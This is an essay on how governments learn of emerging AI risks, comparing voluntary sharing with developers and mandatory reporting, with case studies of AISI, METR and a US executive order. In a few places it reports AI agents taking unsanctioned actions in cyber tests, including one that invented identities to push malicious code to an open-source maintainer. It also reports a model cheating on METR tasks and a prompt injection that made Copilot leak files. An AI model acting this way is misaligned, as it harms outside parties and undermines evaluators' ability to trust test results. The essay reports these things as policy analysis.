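# Horizon scanning for emerging AI risks: voluntary disclosure and mandatory reporting to government

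## What horizon scanning for AI is and what governments need to know

Horizon scanning is a government's systematic search for early signs of risks and opportunities that its current policies do not yet cover. For artificial intelligence, this means working out what AI systems may soon be able to do, who will build them and what harm could follow, while officials still have time to prepare. The few companies that train the most capable systems know most of the relevant facts. People disagree over whether governments should rely on AI developers and academic researchers to share those facts voluntarily, or require developers of foundation models (models trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) to send regular progress updates.

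British officials used horizon scanning long before they worried about AI. Sir Jon Day's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) listed about twenty UK departments and agencies that did it regularly and found no definition that they all shared. Day stressed that scanning does not predict the future and is useful because it leaves a government better prepared. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the Government Office for Science, now gives civil servants a definition that it credits to Day's review: a "systematic examination of information to identify potential threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities", looking beyond the parliamentary term.

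Horizon scanning is fairly simple in practice. *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's manual for such exercises, suggests starting with up to ten people who each write a page a week on a new development and why it might matter. The team then meets to sort the results by likelihood and impact. They draw on academic papers, trade journals, newspapers, social media, other people's scans and interviews with experts. Apart from the interviews, these sources are open to anyone, and relying on them works well for subjects where researchers and journalists report most of what happens.

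### Scanning, monitoring and enforcement

Scanning depends on two routine activities, measurement and monitoring. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing to measure it over time so that officials can see what is changing. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, keeps both definitions and adds that monitors should use a common format so that policymakers can combine the figures.

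Face recognition shows how horizon scanning differs from measurement, monitoring and enforcement. In 2018 the Gender Shades project measured the accuracy of commercial systems from five companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that it varied with a person's gender and skin type. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously, which would have been monitoring. Horizon scanning would have come before any of these tests. They argued that officials who followed benchmark scores in image-recognition research could have foreseen the technology's commercial spread and funded audits before companies deployed it. Enforcement comes last, when a regulator checks a deployed system against a legal limit and acts on the result.

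AI developments are easier to call foreseeable after they have happened. Whittlestone and Clark describe a robotics competition that Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped because, as they understood it, progress had disappointed the company. An analyst who took Amazon's interest as a sign that warehouse automation was imminent would have raised the alarm too soon.

The boundary between horizon scanning and enforcement matters for a more practical reason. The same test result can be useful to a scientist, a forecaster and a prosecutor, and a company that discloses it cannot be sure which of them will read it.

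### The white paper of March 2023

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles to AI in their own sectors, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. A set of central government functions, including horizon scanning, would support the regulators. Horizon-scanning staff would monitor trends in AI development, bring together industry, frontier researchers and academics, and help a separate risk-assessment team identify new risks. The department wanted to centralise this work because some developments cut across regulators' remits or fall between them. It gave large language models (the foundation models behind chatbots) as an example of a technology that no single regulator was likely to cover.

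Both sides of the later argument over mandatory reporting can trace their positions to the white paper. It gave the scanners no power to demand information; they were to learn about AI by convening experts. But in a case study on large language models, the department also suggested monitoring the computing power that developers use for training, which "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". It thought computing power was much easier to assess than data or talent, but expected the measure to become less useful if open-source development spread access to powerful models. In the same case study, the department said specific regulatory action on foundation models would be premature. It then asked in a consultation question whether measuring computing power could help govern them.

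The department also observed that language models had developed beyond expectations in the previous four years. The official definition of horizon scanning begins at the end of a Parliament, which can last five years, but the useful horizon for AI is much closer.

The government only partly followed the plan. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the first version of the central functions was not due until more than a year after publication, and urged the government to start small pilot projects immediately. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to the consultation in February 2024, reporting a new team to monitor risks across sectors and plans for a register of AI risks. It listed eight strands of work on the central function, none of which was called horizon scanning.

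By then much of the work on frontier models, those at or near the highest current level of capability, had gone to the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a research organisation inside the same department. AISI tests models and advises governments, but it is not a regulator. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the department's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the minister pointed to AISI in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026) reports that the security research centre CETaS called that April for a standing AI assessment function for national security, monitoring of emerging approaches to AI, and more secure channels between government and the frontier developers.

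### The information a scanner wants

Governments get the longest notice of a new model when developers report their plans before training starts, because the warning then includes the length of the training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model of standard design, this is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the prediction error of language models falls along a regular curve as compute grows. Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments can learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems by monitoring where developers use large amounts of compute.

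However, compute is a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected the link between the two to weaken if developers found more efficient methods, new architectures or uses for smaller specialised models.

Some of that detail comes from capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do, including dangerous tasks such as cyberattack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the areas the institute has tested over two years. If a model is tested before release, officials learn what the public will soon be able to attempt. The results need careful interpretation because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data. *The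 Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that work on threat models, which describe how a capability would lead to harm, is at an early stage.

Internal deployment is harder to observe. Developers often use a model inside the company before any public release, when outsiders have no product to test and no customers to ask. *The Closing Window* singles out the automation of AI research as a use governments should know about before it becomes possible. If a model speeds up its developer's own research, the next models will arrive sooner than past release dates would suggest. The paper also warns more generally that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

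Incidents show how AI systems fail, and near misses are nearly as informative as accidents. The public record of both is poor. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies on news stories and reports from users, so it leans towards conspicuous failures of released products. It will rarely include an experiment that goes wrong inside a laboratory and harms nobody. In a survey of 51 experts from frontier developers, universities and civil society, cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 96% agreed that developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the appropriate state bodies.

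Effects after release include the number of users, the tasks people give the system, the accidents it causes and the jobs it changes. Outsiders can see much of this, though the developer still holds the usage figures. Trends matter more than totals. For example, Whittlestone and Clark imagined a government that discovered companies were developing AI for offensive hacking much faster than AI for defence, and acted to correct the balance.

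The earlier governments learn of a possible AI risk, the less precise the information is. News of a planned training run gives officials the most time to prepare but the vaguest idea of what to prepare for. A pattern of accidents after release provides specific information about the risk, but it comes too late for the first people harmed.

### GPT-4 and the information gap

Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, without public investment in monitoring, the gap between what companies and governments know would widen, new products would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried laws would follow. Their remedy relied on the openness of AI researchers, who published so quickly and in such detail that an official could estimate training compute by reading papers. Government analysts would study what an ordinary customer could buy, and Whittlestone and Clark said expressly that they were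 not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. They allowed that, in security matters, industry and government might share confidential information about emerging threats.

That reliance looked much less sound after March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described the model's capabilities, limitations and safety properties but withheld its size, hardware and training compute, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI said it would share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. It did not name those parties or mention governments.

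Outsiders had to infer GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month, tried to estimate it by assuming that the model followed the 2020 scaling curves and that its error on computer code was comparable to its error on ordinary language. The result implied a training set about 60 times as large as the data available for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and far larger than any that a developer had reported. One of the assumptions may have been wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI could check which. The research group Epoch, which had catalogued more than 500 notable models by 2023, also had to estimate compute where developers had not published it. As the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, such a database misses unreleased models.

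The institute conceded that OpenAI might have good reasons for secrecy, since published details can help competitors copy a model and can spread dangerous capabilities. It objected to companies deciding what to reveal, because a government can then judge the risk only from what they choose to disclose. This seems to me the stronger half of the argument, and it does not depend on thinking badly of OpenAI. Most of the reasons for not publishing the details are much weaker reasons for withholding them from a government that can keep them confidential.

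### How information can reach a government

Proposals for more "transparency" can mean very different things. A developer may share information voluntarily, under a contract, or under a law that punishes failure to report to the state. It may publish the information or give it to officials in confidence. Reports may be due on fixed dates, at milestones such as the start of training or the release of a model, or only after a harmful or dangerous event. Existing arrangements, several of them from outside AI, combine these features in different ways.

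| Example | Obligation | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Voluntary | Public | Milestone: release of the model |
| AISI's tests of models before release | Voluntary | Confidential in detail, public in aggregate | Milestone: approaching release |
| An algorithm audit under a nondisclosure agreement | Contractual | Confidential to auditor and client | As the contract provides |
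| A UK company's annual accounts | Mandatory | Public | Scheduled: every year |
| Notice of a personal data breach under European data protection law | Mandatory | Confidential to the regulator | Event: within 72 hours |

The audit shows that a contract can keep information from the state as well as give it to the state. A survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that auditors often want to disclose their methods and results, but nondisclosure agreements prevent them. The institute suggested that cloud providers use contracts to require documentation from customers before those customers train models on rented machines.

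Developers let AISI staff test systems before wide use, and AISI publishes a public version of its findings. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), that version covers more than 30 models and presents aggregated results, so readers can follow the trend without learning every weakness AISI found in a particular model.

The timing of a report determines how much warning it can give. A duty like the data-breach rule requires no report until something has gone wrong, so it cannot warn of the first serious failure of a new kind. Progress updates can, because developers make them on a schedule or at set milestones whether or not anything has gone wrong. But a yearly update may miss a model that a company trains and puts to use between two reports, and a milestone update gives less warning if the milestone comes late. OpenAI's report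 on GPT-4, for example, came out with the model, when customers could already use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to request notice when developers planned large training runs, much like the voluntary pilot that Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone had proposed a month earlier. It held a statutory duty in reserve for companies that would not volunteer.

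## The case for voluntary sharing by AI developers

Supporters of voluntary sharing point out that developers have already offered to talk. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, urged the government to accept such offers. A minister can ask a company for access immediately, whereas a reporting duty needs a bill, parliamentary time and a definition of the models it covers.

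That definition is hard to write. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools with its own credentials and network access. Voluntary arrangements can change as the technology does. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions and later moved on to simulated attacks on company networks. This change required the developers' cooperation but no amendment to a statute.

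Supporters also expect people who trust each other to share better information. A form collects answers only to the questions officials thought to ask, but an engineer in a friendly conversation may explain why a test score is misleading or mention odd behaviour that nobody had asked about. The UK government has made this case too. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle said that AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies and stressed that its staff were scientists.

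Companies have less to fear from a scientist than from a regulator, who could use a bad test result against them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator.

Voluntary sharing is also practical for Britain because most of the leading developers are American. The British government would struggle to punish a company in California, but it can still offer one something useful, such as skilled testing before a release.

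### The GovAI pilot

Mulani and Whittlestone set out the most detailed proposal for a voluntary scheme. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, after interviewing policy researchers, UK officials and staff at frontier developers. That same week, three leading developers had promised the UK government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough notice, so they proposed that developers also send a "training run report" for the few new models that used especially large amounts of compute or had especially general capabilities.

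Half of the report would cover capabilities. The developer would describe the model's intended uses, its scores on relevant benchmarks and a full account of the evaluations it had run, including tests for cyberattack, weapon design and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). It would also say who ran the tests, what safeguards were in place and how extensive the tests were, because a clean result from two days of testing means much less than one from two months.

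The other half would cover compute: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the developer networked them, where they were and who supplied them. Developers already have this information because they must budget for a training run. Officials would use it to forecast capabilities and track how efficiently developers use compute.

Developers would send increasingly complete versions of the report before and during training, and before and after deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the government to have at least a month's notice before both training and deployment, if possible. The first version could contain little more than plans and a compute budget, since there would be no model to test. Later versions would add results as training progressed.

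Shortly before release, the developer could also let officials use the finished model. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that this could not replace the report, because developers run some evaluations that the government lacks the skill to repeat, some facts about a model are not apparent from using it, and a report can arrive before the model is finished.

They thought a policy manager and two technical experts, perhaps on secondment, could run the pilot in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit. The team would turn the reports into advice for standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers, and consult academics and other outside organisations on its recommendations.

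Leaks were the most obvious danger, so only a few trusted officials would see unredacted reports. Developers and officials would agree in advance how the team could use each piece of information and whether it could pass it on. Mulani and Whittlestone compared this to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the US cyber security agency uses to show how widely a recipient may share information. Later, the software used to send the reports could enforce some of the rules.

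They also worried that developers might avoid running tests that could reveal risks. They suggested specific assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly protection from liability. They had this concern about their own voluntary scheme, so they evidently did not think voluntary participation alone would reassure companies.

In a footnote, Mulani and Whittlestone warned that "mandatory or redundant information-sharing" might reduce the amount and quality of what developers shared. They therefore proposed voluntary reports to a single body and advised officials to ensure that developers did not receive identical requests from several places. They cited no evidence for the warning, which combines two separate problems. A legal duty might encourage a company to report as little as the law allows. Duplicate requests waste staff time, but several voluntary schemes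 could cause that as easily as several laws, and a single mandatory report would avoid it.

### How AISI gets access

AISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers resemble the model-access part of the GovAI pilot much more than the training run report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

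The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI and developers exchange information. AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It had about 100 employees, some from intelligence agencies and AI companies, and £360 million in government funding.

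Voluntary sharing also benefits developers. Their models are tested by experts who know about classified threats, and they can fix faults before customers or criminals find them. The government sees the model early and learns how well the fixes work.

AISI can also test models under conditions that ordinary customers never get. In July 2026 it ran cyber tests in which the models had internet access and the developers' classifiers for blocking dangerous cyber requests were switched off. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm. The tests put outsiders at some risk, but a government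 that had received only benchmark scores would probably not have learned about these actions.

The arrangement has a large gap because, according to The New York Times, AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and build the leading models. That information is close to what Mulani and Whittlestone wanted in the compute half of their report.

### What the 2026 cyber tests told the government, and when

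AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack step by step. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

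Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its test results six days after the announcement. The model finished all 32 steps of one test in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

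The Last Ones range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

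Officials had some warning before April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* discloses two internal estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was growing. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

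People inside government knew by February that progress was accelerating, at least five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but they did not know how large the next jump would be. AISI gives no date for a ministerial briefing in its post on the model, but ministers could have read the results on 13 April at the latest. In the same post, AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

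A rough measure of the time this gave defenders is the delay before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On those figures, a warning issued with a new closed model gives defenders perhaps half a year.

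AISI was less successful at anticipating the next jump. It spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder range with security features that the earlier ones lacked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI published the result on 1 December and, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), said the speed of progress had surprised it.

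Zero Energy provides only limited evidence because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Early access had produced usable advice within government and for the public, but not a reliable forecast. Access that begins with a finished model will probably never produce one.

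### The US executive order of June 2026

The United States has also chosen voluntary access, although it has far more power over the companies. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

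On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up two things, the first of which was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

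The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

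These terms show how a voluntary scheme can address a company's fears, but they also limit what the government learns. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The framework concerns cyber capabilities, so it does not cover help with biological weapons. It also does not include compute figures or notice of training runs. A government that relied on it alone would learn about a model only when the developer was nearly ready to share it.

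Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress remains free to enact a duty to report, which is different from all three.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the US commerce secretary used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended access for every customer. The think tank RUSI concluded from this that a government can also compel what a company offers voluntarily. The US government is also a very large customer, and RUSI added that companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, because trusted partners may find it easier to win government contracts.

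### Narayan's defence of the British system

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In an interview reported in Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*, he said AISI had access before deployment to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same access. Narayan said he cared about protecting the public and did not want to spend his time "obsessing only with the mechanism". He said he would consider regulation if the voluntary system was no longer enough.

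This is a sensible defence. If the aim is to give capable testers access to new models, Britain had achieved it without a law, and few governments with stronger legal powers had achieved it at all. But Narayan's argument depends on that access continuing, and within two months it was in doubt.

In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had already acknowledged, in a letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, access was restored after 17 days.

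Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was more cautious than in August, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

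### Which benefits depend on sharing being voluntary

One argument for voluntary sharing is that it can start quickly. AISI has tested models since 2023, while the UK government still had no timetable for an AI bill in December 2026. If officials had waited for a statute, they would have known much less about Mythos Preview. This is a reason to begin with voluntary sharing, but it is not a reason to reject a legal duty later.

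Flexibility depends only partly on sharing being voluntary. AISI could replace its tests quickly because it employs people who know how to design them. A legislature can give experts similar freedom by granting them a general power and leaving the details to them. The EU's AI Office, for example, has statutory powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. Voluntary sharing still has an advantage when the companies or models covered need to change, because changing a law's coverage is slower.

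Companies trust AISI largely for its expertise, because its staff find faults that the companies' own teams have missed. They would presumably still want that help if a law also required them to send reports to another body. They might stop trusting AISI if it became the enforcer, but that is a stronger reason to keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies than to have no enforcement.

AISI has also not received everything it could use through trust alone. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators what it called "deep access". IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists partly trained versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers among what they may receive. OpenAI connected the plan to its commitments in a White House accord, after months of criticism over its agents' attacks. Companies can evidently share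 far more about training than AISI was getting in the spring, and political pressure seems to have helped.

Protection from having a bad result used against you comes mainly from confidentiality and limits on use. A voluntary scheme without such limits offers little comfort. A mandatory scheme could include them, for instance by barring prosecutors from using a company's report as evidence. The fear itself is reasonable. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". IT Pro does not suggest that the state got its evidence from voluntary testing, but any company lawyer reading about the case will want to know where test results go. (Whether legal duties actually make companies test less is a separate, empirical question.)

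For Britain, the best argument for voluntary sharing is that getting help from foreign companies depends heavily on goodwill. In September, however, the companies' goodwill was not enough when their own government objected. A British reporting law might have met the same obstacle.

The prospect of legislation is the hardest influence to isolate, because every voluntary arrangement described here has existed alongside it. In a September letter to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in an October speech he promised to legislate wherever necessary. The same day, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) told developers that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements.

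In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The threat of legislation has since become more distant. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants G20 countries to agree common safeguards, including better transparency and incident reporting by developers, before Britain introduces its own AI law, and is aiming for a summit in November 2027. Until then, AISI will have to rely on companies that have little reason to expect a British law soon.

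## What academic and independent researchers can and cannot show governments

Governments can also get early warning from university groups, independent evaluators, and people who run incident databases, survey experts or summarise the science. These researchers have no AI model to sell, and they usually publish their methods for others to check. But most of them can study a model only after its developer has released it.

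The type of research affects what officials can learn and how soon. Security researchers can test any product on the market. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Aim Security Labs found in early 2025 that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files. Incident databases are slower because they record a failure only after it has become public. Surveys show what specialists think, but respondents cannot report facts that developers have kept from them. Interview studies take months. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how people test foundation models, interviewed 16 experts between January and April and published in July.

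Scientific syntheses come last because they rely on work that others have already published. The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it with a secretariat inside AISI. According to IISD, a research institute that works on sustainable development, the advisory panel had members from 28 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries included China, Kenya and Brazil, but not the United States. The report covers crime and cyberattacks, unreliable systems and loss of human control. It also covers effects on jobs and personal autonomy, which a company checking its own product before a launch has less reason to study.

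The International AI Safety Report 2026 came out on 3 February 2026, nine weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Officials who read it would have seen cyberattacks on the list of risks, but they could not have learned from it that a model able to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack was nearly ready.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, publishes one of the most widely cited independent measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cyber security, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the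 task, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the model itself usually works several times faster.

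The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. A trend like this is useful for horizon scanning because officials can project it forward, and hours of human work mean more to them than a benchmark score.

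METR's estimates reach governments partly through other people's reports. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, describes them as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. The estimates and the report are therefore not independent warnings to an official who reads both, and any error in the estimates may also appear in the report.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. It runs each task six times, and people check any run in which the model may have cheated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public. METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic's announcement, whereas AISI, which had early access, published its own tests in six days. METR also warns readers not to treat its series of estimates as complete, and lists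 Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates.

Time-horizon figures apply to particular kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A department that relied on the software trend to predict effects on office jobs could badly misjudge their timing.

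### When the tests run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell from this estimate whether progress had accelerated.

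By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The task lengths are also somewhat uncertain. In March METR (2026) examined its modelling assumptions and suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

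With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was cheating. In its predeployment evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard test software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. An official who wanted to extend the trend would have had to choose between these two figures, neither of which METR considered reliable.

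METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one task METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

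These results show a government that models are still weaker at work that requires judgement than at work a computer can check automatically, which the original series could not show. But skilled people have to mark some of the answers, so tests of this kind will probably remain slow and expensive.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Independent evaluators sometimes test models before release, on terms they agree with the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days, then reviewed and edited the text before METR signed off the final version, according to the summary of METR's evaluation (METR, 2026).

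METR learned much more between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and examine test scores for unreleased models and internal information about training and compute. Their main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It was very uncertain about that estimate but confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

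Anthropic's estimate of how much its AI development had accelerated rested partly on models that no outsider could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying pace, a reading that the internal models rule out.

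Mowshowitz also says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a government had polled specialists like these in the summer, they would probably have given a reassuring answer, which would have been wrong if METR's later estimate is right.

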